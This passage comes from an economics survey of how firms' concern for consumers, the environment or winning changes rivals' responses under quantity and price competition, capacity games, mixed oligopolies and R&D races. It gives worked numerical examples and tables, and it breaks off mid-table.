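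When owners can make their managers either more or less aggressive, quantity competition and price competition lead to similar prices. With γ = 0.5, quantity-setting owners each choose a concern of 0.080, and the price falls from 0.400 to 0.370. Price-setting owners choose to make their managers softer, and the price rises from 0.333 to 0.366. The remaining gap would close if owners had the fuller control over incentives that Miller and Pazgal assume.

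### Concern about pollution works the other way

Owners who want to look responsible and soften competition could adopt a social concern that leads the firm to sell less. Suppose each unit causes pollution, and firm 1 subtracts 0.1 from its objective for each unit either firm sells. Under price competition, firm 1 charges 0.360 instead of 0.333, the rival raises its price to 0.340, and firm 1's profit rises from 0.1481 to 0.1488. Under quantity competition, firm 1 cuts its output to 0.347, the rival expands to 0.413, and firm 1's profit falls from 0.1600 to 0.1548. Concern for buyers had the opposite effect on profit in both cases.

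Xu, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Emission tax and strategic environmental corporate social responsibility in a Cournot–Bertrand comparison*, model two private firms that can also pay to clean up their emissions. The government taxes emissions, and each owner decides how much weight the firm's manager should give to environmental damage. When the government sets the tax first, owners give environmental damage no weight under quantity competition but some weight under price competition, where this concern raises both firms' prices. The concern is strongest when goods are fairly similar (γ of about 0.7). It is weaker when they are nearly identical or when they are very different, in the latter case because there is little rivalry to soften.

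The order of decisions matters. If owners commit to a level of concern before the government sets the tax, they choose more of it under quantity competition than under price competition. Their commitment then affects the government as well as the rival. The tax is lower when firms move first, so one likely motive is to persuade the government that a lower tax is enough. Environmental concern under quantity competition therefore doesn't prove that rivals fail to expand output.

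The argument about rivals' responses also explains half of the switch in signs that Xu and colleagues found in 2025 between a state-owned and a private firm. It fits the private owner, whose environmental incentives are positive only under price competition. The state-owned firm's incentives follow the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that its owner also cares about buyers and total welfare, so under price competition it gains little from raising prices and prefers a manager who keeps them down.

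When the firms can also choose whether to adopt environmental incentives, only the public firm adopts them under quantity competition, while both firms do under price competition. But the public firm's incentives are negative under price competition, so the number of firms with an environmental policy would be a misleading measure of how much they care about the environment. The study also finds that coordinating on one mode of competition can harm society when goods are close substitutes and pollution is very damaging.

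### Goods that people use together

So far the goods have been substitutes. With complementary goods, such as computer hardware and software, buyers who get one want more of the other, so γ in the example is negative. The rival's best response slopes downward, because when firm 1 cuts its price, demand for firm 2's good rises and firm 2 can charge more.

With γ = −0.5 and no concern, both firms charge 0.600 and earn 0.480. If firm 1 adopts a weight of 1/3, it cuts its price to 0.474, and firm 2 raises its price to 0.632. Firm 2's increase hurts firm 1 because a more expensive complement reduces firm 1's sales, whereas a rival's price increase usually helps a firm. Firm 1's profit falls to 0.449, while firm 2's rises to 0.532. Profit-seeking owners therefore also choose no concern when the goods are complements.

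Both firms would be better off, though, if they could agree to show the same concern. If both adopt a weight of 1/3, each charges 0.500 and earns 0.500, which maximizes their joint profit. Consumer surplus rises from 0.320 to 0.500. Without an agreement, each firm charges too much because it ignores how its high price reduces the other firm's sales. Some concern for buyers would correct this. Both firms earn more than they would with no concern as long as the shared weight is below 5/9. Above that, they charge too little.

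But each owner would rather let the other firm cut its price. If firm 2 is concerned, firm 1 earns 0.532 by maximizing profit and 0.500 by showing concern too. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike the one under quantity competition, it leaves the firms with too little concern. An agreement to lower prices would help both firms and their buyers.

When goods are complements, concern is profitable under quantity competition without any agreement. Firm 1's extra output raises demand for firm 2's good, so firm 2 produces more, which raises demand for firm 1's good. At γ = −0.5, each owner chooses a weight of about 0.22, and each firm's profit rises from 0.444 to 0.461. *Why firms should care for consumers* (Ohnishi, 2023) studies the same case with a given weight that is equal for both firms. Profit rises until the weight reaches 1, where each firm earns 0.500. The owners in the example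 stop at 0.22 because each considers only its own firm's profit.

### Buyers who pay more for responsible firms

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm point out that their zero result depends on the assumption that a firm's social concern affects demand only through prices. If buyers prefer to deal with a responsible firm, the firm's concern also makes its product different from the rival's, and may pay for itself.

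Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña (2024), in *How does corporate altruism affect oligopolistic competition?*, study two price-setting firms whose buyers care how altruistic each firm is. Buyers cannot observe this directly. They see only whether a firm does something visible and costly, such as getting an outside certificate or funding a charity program, and draw conclusions from it. The firms then set prices to maximize profit. Let t measure how strongly buyers prefer one firm's product for reasons unrelated to altruism, v how much they value altruism, and G the gap between the two firms' reputations. The firm with the better reputation charges

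t + vG/3

and the other firm charges t − vG/3. With t = 1, v = 1 and G = 0.5, the better-regarded firm charges 1.17 and sells to 58 percent of buyers. Before the cost of the visible activity, it earns 0.68, compared with 0.50 if the reputations were equal. The rival lowers its price to 0.83 and earns 0.35. So the rival still responds with a price cut, and the cut takes away more than a third of what the firm would otherwise have gained. The gain is large enough to survive it.

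In this model buyers pay a higher price for the reputation, whereas a firm that puts weight on consumer surplus charges less. A firm can combine the two kinds of responsibility, and a small preference among buyers is enough to make up for the lost profit. In the running example with γ = 0.5, adopting a weight of 0.1 lowers firm 1's profit by 0.0014. Firm 1 would earn as much as before if buyers were willing to pay about 0.0035 more for each unit from such a firm, roughly one percent of its price. Under price competition, many other benefits could also outweigh the loss from a small concern, including some that the model leaves out, such as easier hiring.

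The main difficulty is that buyers have to believe the firm's concern is real. Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis (2012), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, treat responsibility as a credence good, a quality that buyers cannot check and so must form expectations about. Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña assume that visible activities cost an altruistic firm less than a selfish one. The most altruistic firms then always carry them out, the least altruistic never do, and those in between do so only if the rival does not. Buyers can therefore learn something from the activity, though not exactly how altruistic a firm is. They would learn nothing from a charity program that a selfish firm could fund just as cheaply.

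The same model offers an explanation for why several studies find more social responsibility where competition is stronger. When buyers care only a little about altruism, few firms run visible social programs. Stiffer price competition then leads more firms to start them, because a good reputation is an advantage that rivals cannot simply undercut. When buyers care a lot, most firms already run such programs, so one more hardly improves a firm's reputation, and stiffer competition leads firms to cut prices and drop the programs.

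Flammer (2015), one of the studies that fit the first case, found that domestic companies became more socially engaged after tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition. The first case seems to explain such findings better than the idea that firms in crowded markets hope to drive out rivals, because these studies mostly measure the kind of visible activity that the model describes. But they do not show how much buyers care, so they cannot rule out other explanations.

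### Sincere concern that lowers profit

A sincere firm keeps its concern even if nobody pays extra for it. Under price competition, this costs the firm little and benefits buyers much more. With a weight of 0.1, firm 1 loses 0.0014 in profit and buyers gain 0.0105, about seven times as much. Part of that gain comes from the rival, whose profit falls by 0.0041, but total surplus still rises.

Firm 1 earns more than its rival, 0.1467 compared with 0.1440. This holds for any weight below 5/9, although firm 1 would always earn more without the concern. So a moderately concerned firm is in no danger if investors compare it with its competitors, or if the less profitable firm must leave the market first. It is in danger if investors can see what it would have earned as a profit maximizer, for instance because someone offers to buy the company and run it that way.

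The rival keeps some business when the goods are different, even if firm 1's social concern is extreme. At θ = 1, firm 1 sells at cost and earns nothing. The rival charges 0.25, sells a third of a unit and earns 0.083, whereas under quantity competition with identical goods it would sell nothing.

*What if Marketers Put Customers Ahead of Profits?* (Shriver and Srinivasan, 2014) studies this kind of firm in more detail. The concerned firm maximizes consumer surplus while earning at least a minimum profit, and it competes against a profit maximizer. The minimum can range from zero, as for a nonprofit, to what the firm would have earned by maximizing profit. Nonprofit hospitals and universities compete with for-profit ones in roughly this way. The firms first choose product quality, one after the other, and then set prices at the same time.

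The study measures the result as a share of the consumer surplus that buyers would get if the market worked as well as possible. How much buyers gain from the firm's sacrifice depends on the kind of cost and on which firm chooses quality first. Software, for example, has a fixed cost of quality because it costs a lot to develop and little to copy. In such a market, if the concerned firm chooses its quality first, buyers get 45 percent of the possible surplus when the firm must earn as much as a profit maximizer, and 99 percent when it is a nonprofit. If it chooses second, the figures are 40 and 52 percent. A nonprofit that chooses after a profit-seeking rival can therefore give up all its profit and add little to what buyers get.

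If better quality makes each unit more expensive instead, the order matters less. A nonprofit gets buyers 94 percent of the possible surplus whether it chooses first or second. A concerned firm that must earn a normal profit gets them 70 percent if it chooses second and 57 percent if it chooses first. These results assume that the rival knows and believes the concerned firm's objective and that both firms have the same costs. A nonprofit that finds it harder to raise money or attract managers would do worse.

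Some evidence suggests that firms with a concern of this size exist. Shriver and Srinivasan mention a study of milk sales in Singapore by Park (2013), which estimates that one seller gives consumer surplus one-seventh the weight of profit, or about 0.14. In the running example, a firm with that weight would lose 1.6 percent of its profit under price competition, and consumer surplus would rise by about 5 percent.

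## Firms that build capacity first and set prices later

Most companies choose a quantity when they decide how large a plant to build, and later choose a price for its output. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, modeled the two decisions in that order and found that the result matches that of quantity competition.

In their model, two identical firms first build capacity, paying for each unit. After seeing each other's capacity, they set prices simultaneously, and each can produce up to its capacity at no further cost. The goods are identical, so buyers go to the cheaper firm first and the other firm serves whoever is left. Each firm builds exactly the Cournot quantity, and both charge the price at which buyers take everything the two firms can produce. Without capacity limits, price competition would drive the price down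 to cost.

### Why limited capacity prevents a price war

Suppose demand is p = 1 − q₁ − q₂, as in the quantity example, and each unit of capacity costs 0.4. Under quantity competition each firm would produce 0.2, the price would be 0.6, and each would earn 0.04. If the firms instead build 0.2 units of capacity each and then set prices, neither gains by charging anything other than 0.6. Both already sell everything they can make at that price, so a price cut brings no extra sales. A firm that charges more loses more revenue from the drop in sales than it gains from the higher price.

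Building more capacity and then undercutting the rival does not pay either. If the rival's capacity is y, a firm earns the most by selling (1 − y)/2 to the buyers the rival leaves. As long as neither firm's capacity exceeds this amount, both sell out. If one firm builds more than this, Kreps and Scheinkman show that the firms vary their prices unpredictably, and the larger firm's expected revenue stays at ((1 − y)/2)² however much it adds. Neither firm therefore builds the extra units, as long as the last unit of capacity costs more than zero.

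In such an industry, a rival makes its important decision when it chooses how much to build, before firms set prices. An outsider who saw only the price-setting might expect the rival to answer a socially concerned firm with price cuts. Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their model to describe any actual industry. They concluded that nobody can settle in the abstract whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on what firms decide, when they decide it and what they know by then.

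### Where the result fails

The result depends on which buyers the lower-priced firm serves before it runs out. Kreps and Scheinkman assume that it serves the most eager buyers, leaving the least eager for the higher-priced firm. Suppose capacity costs only 0.1, so that each firm builds 0.3, the price is 0.4 and each firm's revenue is 0.12. If one firm raises its price to 0.5, it sells 0.2 and its revenue falls to 0.10. But if the lower-priced firm serves buyers at random, some eager buyers are left over, so the higher-priced firm sells 0.25 at 0.5 and its revenue rises to 0.125. Either firm could gain this way, so the Cournot outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

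Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, therefore consider the Cournot outcome unlikely. They expect tougher competition than the Cournot model predicts, and they expect firms of unequal size to charge different prices. Their objection is weaker when capacity is expensive. When capacity costs 0.4, the price is already above 0.5, the price that brings in the most revenue, so raising it doesn't increase revenue under random service either.

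Bakó and Tasnádi (2015), in *The Kreps-Scheinkman game in mixed duopolies*, review other limits of the result. It can fail if firms' production costs differ enough in the pricing stage, or if firms don't know demand when they build. It does extend to more than two firms when their costs are identical. Uncertain demand is probably the most serious problem in practice, because a plant can take years to build. If demand turns out lower than expected, firms have idle capacity and a reason to cut prices.

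### Concern in building and concern in pricing

A company's concern for buyers may affect how much it builds, what it charges, or both. In the table, firm 1 puts a weight of 1/3 on consumer surplus, first only when choosing capacity and then only when setting its price. Capacity costs 0.4, and firm 2 maximizes profit and knows about firm 1's concern.

| | No concern | Concern only in building | Concern only in pricing |
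|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of firm 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Capacity of firm 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Price | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 0.040 | 0.0225 | 0.040 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

When firm 1 cares about buyers as it chooses its capacity, firm 2 builds less and firm 1 earns more, as under quantity competition. This concern is also harder to abandon than a promise in a charter, because once firm 1 has built 0.3 and firm 2 has built 0.15, firm 1 earns the most by selling its whole capacity, even if it no longer cares about buyers.

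Firm 1's social concern has no effect at the pricing stage here because the firm is already selling all it can produce. If it lowered its price by one cent, it would lose a cent on every unit and its buyers would gain a cent, but firm 1 values that gain at only a third of a cent.

When firms have spare capacity and their goods differ somewhat, however, the price example applies. The rival answers firm 1's lower price with a cut of its own, and firm 1's profit falls. A company whose concern affects only its prices therefore gains nothing from it, whether or not its plants are full.

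Building more capacity gives a firm less advantage when capacity is cheap. If capacity costs 0.1, a weight of 1/3 would lead firm 1 to build 0.45 under quantity competition, and firm 2 would build 0.225. But firm 2 can foresee that firm 1's pricing department, if it cares only about revenue, would sell about 0.39 and leave the rest idle. The most profitable capacity for firm 1 is 0.367, which earns it 0.098, compared with 0.090 without social concern. This gain disappears as the cost of capacity approaches zero.

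Firm 1 can sell the larger plant's full output only if capacity costs at least 0.2. If its social concern also guides its pricing, it is more reluctant to raise prices, and a capacity cost of 0.08 is enough. Concern in pricing therefore helps the firm by making a large plant a more believable threat.

### A public firm that builds

The extreme case of social concern is a state-owned, or public, firm that maximizes total surplus. Economists call a market with both public and private firms a mixed oligopoly, or a mixed duopoly if it has two firms. Bakó and Tasnádi give Amtrak, the American passenger railway, and New Zealand's Kiwibank as examples of public firms. Unlike a socially concerned firm with a weight of 1, a public firm also counts its rival's profit.

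In their model the firms build capacity and then set prices, and the outcome is again the same as under quantity competition. In one example, demand is the same as above, and capacity q costs the private firm q²/6 and the public firm q²/4. If both firms maximized profit, the private firm would build 0.31 and the other 0.28. With a public firm, the private firm builds only 0.20 and the public firm builds 0.53, and the price falls from 0.41 to 0.27.

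The private firm survives in this example because unit costs rise with output. If unit costs are constant, it survives only when its cost is lower than the public firm's. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) shows that if both firms have the same constant unit cost, the public firm expands until price equals cost and private firms produce nothing. The concerned firm in the quantity example did the same at a weight of 1.

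### Offering a price or a quantity

A firm may also choose how it competes. It can offer a price contract, setting a price and selling as much as buyers want, or a quantity contract, setting an amount and accepting whatever price sells it. *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly* (Singh and Vives, 1984) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a contract type before they compete. Whatever the other firm chooses, each does best with a quantity contract if the goods are substitutes and a price contract if they are complements.

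In the price example with γ = 0.5, a profit maximizer earns about 0.160 with a quantity contract and 0.148 with a price contract, whichever contract its rival offers. The quantity contract earns more because it leads the rival to price less aggressively. A firm that has fixed its quantity will let its price fall to keep its sales, so the rival gains fewer customers by cutting its own price. If the rival cuts its price by 0.03, it gains 0.03 in sales, compared with 0.04 against a firm with a fixed price.

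Buyers would prefer price contracts in this example. *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies* (Häckner, 2000) finds that this ranking depends on there being only two firms. With more firms, prices may be higher under price competition if the goods are complements and differ greatly in quality. If the goods are substitutes, the firms with the best products may earn more under price competition.

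Social concern can reverse the choice of contract. Kopel studies a concerned firm facing a profit maximizer and finds that equilibria with price contracts and equilibria with quantity contracts may coexist. To see how concern changes the choice in the running example, suppose firm 1 sincerely gives consumer surplus a weight of 0.5. Each cell below shows firm 1's objective value, then firm 2's profit.

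| | Firm 2 offers a quantity | Firm 2 offers a price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 offers a quantity | 0.3081, 0.1210 | 0.3081, 0.1225 |
| Firm 1 offers a price | 0.3100, 0.1200 | 0.3100, 0.1235 |

Both firms now do better with a price contract, whatever the other does. Firm 1 prefers one because it makes firm 2 compete harder, which benefits buyers. Firm 2 prefers one because firm 1 can then help only its own customers, as in the price example, and so expands less.

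When the weight is about 0.3 or less, both firms still choose quantity contracts. For weights between about 0.40 and 0.45, firm 2 does best by offering the same type of contract as firm 1. This matching probably allows both types of equilibrium to exist at once.

Kopel also finds that total welfare may be lower under price competition. In the example, this happens when the goods are less alike, with γ = 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. Total surplus is then 0.718 under price competition and 0.720 under quantity competition, and consumer surplus is 0.344 compared with 0.354. These differences are small, but they run against the usual presumption that buyers should prefer price competition. The firms have few customers to take from each other, so price competition does little to lower prices. Firm 1 also sells less than under quantity competition, because its social concern covers only its own customers.

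Fanti and Buccella (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility and the choice of price versus quantities*, find similar reversals when private firms are socially responsible. Price contracts can be the best choice even when the products are substitutes, and price competition can be less efficient than quantity competition.

The reversal is complete when one public firm competes with one private firm. Basak and Wang (2019), in *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D*, report a 2012 result by Matsumura and Ogawa that both firms prefer price contracts, whether the goods are substitutes or complements. Basak and Wang find that this still holds when both firms also spend on research that lowers their costs, but they cite a later study in which firms compete on quantity again when several private firms face one public firm.

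### Who moves first beside a public firm

Firms can also choose when to act. In Hamilton and Slutsky's (1990) model, each firm first decides whether to move early or late. If both pick the same time, they choose their prices or quantities simultaneously. Otherwise the early firm leads and the late firm responds. *Endogenous Timing of R&D Decisions and Privatization Policy with Research Spillovers* (Lee and Muminov, 2020) summarizes this line of work's findings. Two profit-maximizing firms move simultaneously when they compete in quantities and one after the other when they compete in prices. The pattern reverses if one of the firms is public.

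The table shows why. The rows for two profit maximizers use the quantity example and the price example with γ = 0.5. The quantity rows for the public firm and its rival use Bakó and Tasnádi's costs, and the price rows use the price example with a public firm in place of firm 1. The table reports total surplus for the public firm and profits for all other firms.

| | Moves first | Same time | Moves second |
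|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities: either of two profit maximizers | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Quantities: public firm | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.407 |
| Quantities: its private rival | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| Prices: either of two profit maximizers | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Prices: public firm | 0.628 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Prices: its private rival | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.097 |

When two profit-maximizing firms compete in quantities, both move early, because each earns more by leading and less by following than by moving at the same time. When they compete in prices, each would rather lead or follow than move at the same time, so one moves early and the other waits.

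When a public firm and a private firm choose quantities at the same time, the public firm produces more than is best for its own goals, because it displaces output that the private firm could make at lower cost. If the public firm moves first, it produces less, and the private firm produces more. If it moves second, the private firm expands first and the public firm adjusts. Both firms do better in either order than when they move at once, so they move in sequence.

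When a public and a private firm compete on price, the public firm would use the lead to lower its rival's price, while the private firm would use it to raise the public firm's price. Each is worse off as the follower, so both set their prices early.

Models in this field differ on which firm leads in quantities. Poyago-Theotoky notes that early work assumed an order, with the public firm leading in one study and following in another. Lee and Muminov report that private leadership is the more robust outcome in later studies with quantity competition. In the example above, both orders are equilibria, and total surplus is higher when the private firm leads.

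Lee and Muminov study the timing of research spending when part of what one firm learns also lowers the other's costs. If both firms maximize profit and less than a quarter of the cost reduction spills over, their research efforts are strategic substitutes and they invest simultaneously. Above a quarter, the efforts are strategic complements and one firm waits for the other to invest. If one firm is public, the two always invest in sequence, and the public firm leads at intermediate spillovers. A firm may therefore respond to its rival's research by cutting or raising its own, depending on how much they learn from each other, even when they later compete in quantities.

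## Winner-take-all races, where costs and position decide the response

In the markets described so far, a firm that tries a little harder sells a little more. In a winner-take-all race, firms spend money on research and only the first to succeed gets the prize, such as a patent. When a firm learns that a rival badly wants to win, it may speed up or slow down, depending on when the firms pay for their research, who is ahead, and what the concerned firm cares about.

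A firm in a race responds to its effective prize, the full difference it sees between winning and losing. Suppose a patent is worth 1 to either of two firms. Firm 1 also believes the public would be better off if firm 1 held the patent, and values that benefit at another 1. Its effective prize is then 2, while firm 2, which wants only profit, has an effective prize of 1.

### Two patent races

Economists model research as a gamble on when the breakthrough comes. A firm's hazard rate is its chance per year of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. In this example, a firm that spends x has a hazard rate of √x, so doubling the hazard rate takes four times the money, and a hazard rate of h costs h². Both firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the firms have hazard rates h₁ and h₂, a prize of P₁ is worth this much to firm 1 today, before costs:

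P₁h₁ / (0.1 + h₁ + h₂)

The early models differ in when the firms pay. In Glenn Loury's model of 1979, each firm pays once, at the start, as it would for a laboratory building. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed this in 1980, so that each firm pays every year until someone wins, as it would for scientists' salaries. The value of the race to firm 1 is

paid up front: V₁ = P₁h₁ / (0.1 + h₁ + h₂) − h₁²

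paid until someone wins: V₁ = (P₁h₁ − h₁²) / (0.1 + h₁ + h₂)

When firms pay until someone wins, a breakthrough gives firm 1 its prize but ends a race that was worth V₁, so the gain is P₁ − V₁. A slightly higher hazard rate costs 2h₁ per unit. Firm 1 therefore chooses

h₁ = (P₁ − V₁) / 2

With a prize of 1 for each firm, this gives 3h² − 0.8h − 0.1 = 0, so each has a hazard rate of 0.359 and the race is worth 0.281 to each. If firm 1's effective prize rose to 2 and firm 2 did not react, firm 1 would raise its hazard rate to 0.604. But the larger prize for firm 1 makes firm 2 more likely to lose, so the race is worth only 0.217 to firm 2. Because firm 2 gives up less by ending the race, its gain from a breakthrough rises from 0.719 to 0.783. Firm 2 therefore speeds up, and the hazard rates settle at 0.615 for firm 1 and 0.392 for firm 2.

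When firms pay up front, firm 2 has to decide what an extra bit of speed adds to its discounted chance of winning. The best hazard rate satisfies

P₂(0.1 + h₁) / (0.1 + h₁ + h₂)² = 2h₂

Each firm starts with a hazard rate of 0.351, where both sides equal 0.702. When firm 1 raises its rate to 0.499, the left side drops to 0.664 for firm 2. Firm 2's money is less likely to decide the outcome against a faster opponent, and firm 2 can't save any of that money by finishing early, so it cuts its hazard rate to 0.340.

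| | Paid until someone wins: P₁ = 1 | P₁ = 2 | Paid up front: P₁ = 1 | P₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of firm 1 | 0.359 | 0.615 | 0.351 | 0.499 |
| Hazard rate of firm 2 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 0.281 | 0.214 | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 0.281 | 0.215 | 0.315 | 0.246 |

Profit here is the value of the patent minus research costs, excluding firm 1's satisfaction at having won. Firm 1's profit falls in both races because a concern this large leads it to overspend. A small concern is a better test of the strategic effect. When firms pay up front, a concern that adds about 4 percent to firm 1's prize raises its profit, but only by about 0.0001. When they pay until someone wins, even a small concern lowers profit. In that case, a profit-seeking owner would prefer a firm that acts as if the prize were slightly smaller. With an effective prize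 of 0.92, firm 1 slows to 0.336, its rival slows to 0.355, and firm 1 earns about 0.0008 more than before.

These gains are tiny compared with those in the quantity example, where the right weight raised profit by an eighth. An owner would hardly adopt a social concern just to get them. If the concern is sincere, the rival's response still matters because it determines how fast the whole race runs.

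The up-front race does not always make the rival retreat either. When firm 1 speeds up, the left side of firm 2's condition falls only if h₂ is less than h₁ + 0.1. If firm 2 is already faster than that, it responds by speeding up further. So even in the simplest race, knowing when each firm pays its costs is not enough to predict the rival's response.

### Caring who wins and caring that someone wins

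A firm may want the discovery for reasons other than a belief that it should hold the patent itself. It might mainly fear what the rival would do with the patent, or it might want the world to have the discovery and not mind who makes it. Separating these cases requires a value for losing as well as for winning. The table uses the race in which firms pay until someone wins, and Firm 2 still cares only about profit.

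| What firm 1 cares about | Value of its own win | Value of the rival's win | Hazard rate of firm 1 | Hazard rate of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1 | 0 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Profit and its own win | 2 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.392 |
| Profit and the rival not winning | 1 | −1 | 0.567 | 0.387 |
| Profit and the discovery | 2 | 1 | 0.419 | 0.369 |
| Only the discovery | 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.295 |

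The effective prize is 2 in the second and third rows, but the firm that fears its rival's win is slightly slower because it also benefits from every year in which nobody wins. In a contest that ends at a fixed date, only the difference between winning and losing would matter.

In the bottom row, the firm that cares most purely about the discovery does the least to bring it about, because its rival will probably make the discovery anyway and firm 1 would only pay to get it a little sooner. Alone, firm 1 would choose a hazard rate of 0.232. Against a rival at 0.359 it would choose 0.098, and against a rival at 0.5 only 0.078. The rival also slows down, because it faces less competition, and the average wait for the discovery grows from 1.4 years to 2.5.

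Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives the general rule for such races. A firm speeds up in response to a faster rival if losing is worth less to it than staying in the race, and slows down if losing is worth more. A faster rival makes a loss more likely. If losing is worse than carrying on, this makes the race less valuable, so the firm gains more from a breakthrough that ends it. If losing is better, the firm has less reason to hurry.

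Profit-seeking firms can be in the same position. Patents are often weak, and a firm that can copy the winner cheaply has little reason to hurry. Doraszelski compares a race in which the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing with a race in which each gets 0.23. He sets the discount rate at 5 percent and makes research half as expensive as in the example above. When the winner takes all, each firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.167, while two cooperating firms would choose 0.085. When the loser can copy immediately and for free, each firm chooses only 0.073, while cooperating firms would choose 0.129. Competing firms therefore do more research than they would choose together when the loser gets nothing, and less when the loser can copy freely.

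A firm that cares about both the discovery and its own profit usually behaves like the ordinary racer, speeding up when its rival does. Doraszelski cites a test for this from a 1989 study by Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, which compares how hard a firm would work with no rival and against an infinitely fast one. In the running example, a firm that values its own patent at 1 and the discovery at s would choose √(0.11 + 0.1s) − 0.1 without a rival and 0.5 against an infinitely fast one. The second figure is higher unless s exceeds 2.5, so the firm slows down for a faster rival only if it values the discovery more than two and a half times as much as its patent. The threshold is higher for a more patient firm, which has a lower discount rate.

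So a charter that commits a firm to "the benefit of everyone" could have almost opposite effects in a race. If its writers think everyone benefits only when their firm wins, the firm will race harder than a profit maximizer, but if they think everyone benefits whichever firm wins, it may nearly stop racing.

### Favorites and underdogs

Not every contest is a race against the clock. Firms also compete for licenses, government contracts and standards that someone will win by a certain date. In a common model, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a firm that supplies two thirds of the effort wins two times out of three. Economists also use the model for lobbying and sports. With efforts e₁ and e₂, each costing 1 per unit, firm 1 maximizes

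P₁e₁ / (e₁ + e₂) − e₁

and firm 2 does the same with its own prize. Firm 2's best response is

e₂ = √(P₂e₁) − e₁

With P₂ = 1, this response rises until firm 1's effort reaches 0.25, where the two firms are level, and then falls. Extra effort counts most in a close contest. If firm 2 is ahead, more effort from firm 1 makes the contest closer, which gives firm 2 reason to try harder too. If firm 2 is behind or level, more effort from firm 1 makes the contest more one-sided, and firm 2 reduces its effort.

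A firm's concern about who wins can make its rival cut or raise its effort, depending on whether the firm starts level with the rival or behind it. When both prizes are 1, each firm puts in effort of 0.25. If concern about who wins raises firm 1's effective prize to 2, firm 1 raises its effort to 0.44 and the rival cuts its effort to 0.22. Now suppose firm 1 starts out weaker because a win would bring it only 0.5, while the rival's prize is still 1. Firm 1 then puts in 0.11 and the rival 0.22. If the same kind of concern raises firm 1's effective prize to 1, both firms put in 0.25.

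The weaker firm's concern reduces its profit from 0.056 to zero, because it spends 0.25 on an even chance of winning a prize worth 0.5 in money. The rival's profit falls from 0.444 to 0.25. In the case with prizes of 2 and 1, firm 1's profit, again counting only money, falls only from 0.25 to 0.222.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, finds that when a firm can commit to its effort in advance, the favorite (the firm more likely to win) commits to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and the underdog commits to less. Suppose winning is worth 1.2 to one firm and 1 to the other, entirely in money. The favorite earns 0.357 and could raise this to 0.360 by adopting enough concern to act as if winning were worth 1.5. The underdog earns 0.207 and could raise this to 0.208, but only by acting as if winning were worth 0.86. So in a contest a profit-seeking owner adopts a concern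 for winning only if the firm is the favorite.

Two equal firms have no reason to adopt social concern. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proves that committing to an effort level never helps a firm in a contest between two equal firms, but does help when there are more than two. With three equal firms and a prize of 1, each puts in 0.222 of effort and earns 0.111. If one of them raises its effective prize to 1.5, it puts in 0.375, the others each cut back to 0.188, and its profit rises to 0.125. Each of the others makes less than half of the total effort, so it behaves like an underdog. Dixit similarly finds that with many players, any one of them will overcommit as long as none of its rivals is more likely to win than to lose.

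In a race, the motive to show concern therefore grows when the number of firms rises, at least from two to three, whereas in quantity competition it shrinks as more firms join. With very many contestants, each contributes so little of the total effort that its commitment can hardly affect the others.

Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favorites who could move first put in more effort than they would have if both players had moved at once. Underdogs often, but not always, gave the best response to the effort they saw. Together, the players used up significantly more of the prize when the favorite could commit, which suggests that a firm can't count on its determination to make a contest cheaper.

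### When progress adds up

In the races above, a firm that has worked for years without a breakthrough is no closer to one than a firm that started yesterday. In most research, past work does bring a firm closer, and firms can often see how far their rivals have come. The study of such races goes back to Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose own model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds a shared risk of disaster.

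Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed that if each firm sees the other's progress at once and a lead is certain to hold, a firm that falls slightly behind gives up, since it would spend money and lose anyway. Competition continues when the laggard can overtake the leader. This can happen because one lucky breakthrough is enough to change the order, or because the leader learns too late that its rival has been catching up. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, chance affects every step. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder the closer they are to each other.

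A version of the running example shows why. A firm needs two breakthroughs to win, and both firms pay until one of them wins. Both start with a hazard rate of 0.170. When one has a breakthrough, it raises its rate to 0.265 because it is now one step from the prize. The other lowers its rate to 0.121 because it needs two breakthroughs before the leader has one, and the race is worth only 0.040 to it. But if it catches up, both firms raise their rates to 0.359, and the race runs nearly twice as fast as it did with one firm ahead.

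In this version the laggard slows down but never quits. It would quit if staying in the race had a fixed cost, such as the upkeep of a laboratory. If that cost is 0.02 a year, roughly a seventh of what each firm spends on research when both are one step from the end, a firm gives up as soon as it falls one step behind, so the first breakthrough decides the race. Each firm also works harder at the start, raising its effort to 0.204, partly because it knows this.

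The effect of concern also depends on the firms' positions in the race. The next table shows the hazard rate of firm 2, the profit-seeking rival, at each stage when there is no fixed cost. Firm 1 either cares only about profit or has an effective prize of 2 because it cares who wins.

| Where the rival stands | Rival's hazard rate if P₁ = 1 | Rival's hazard rate if P₁ = 2 |
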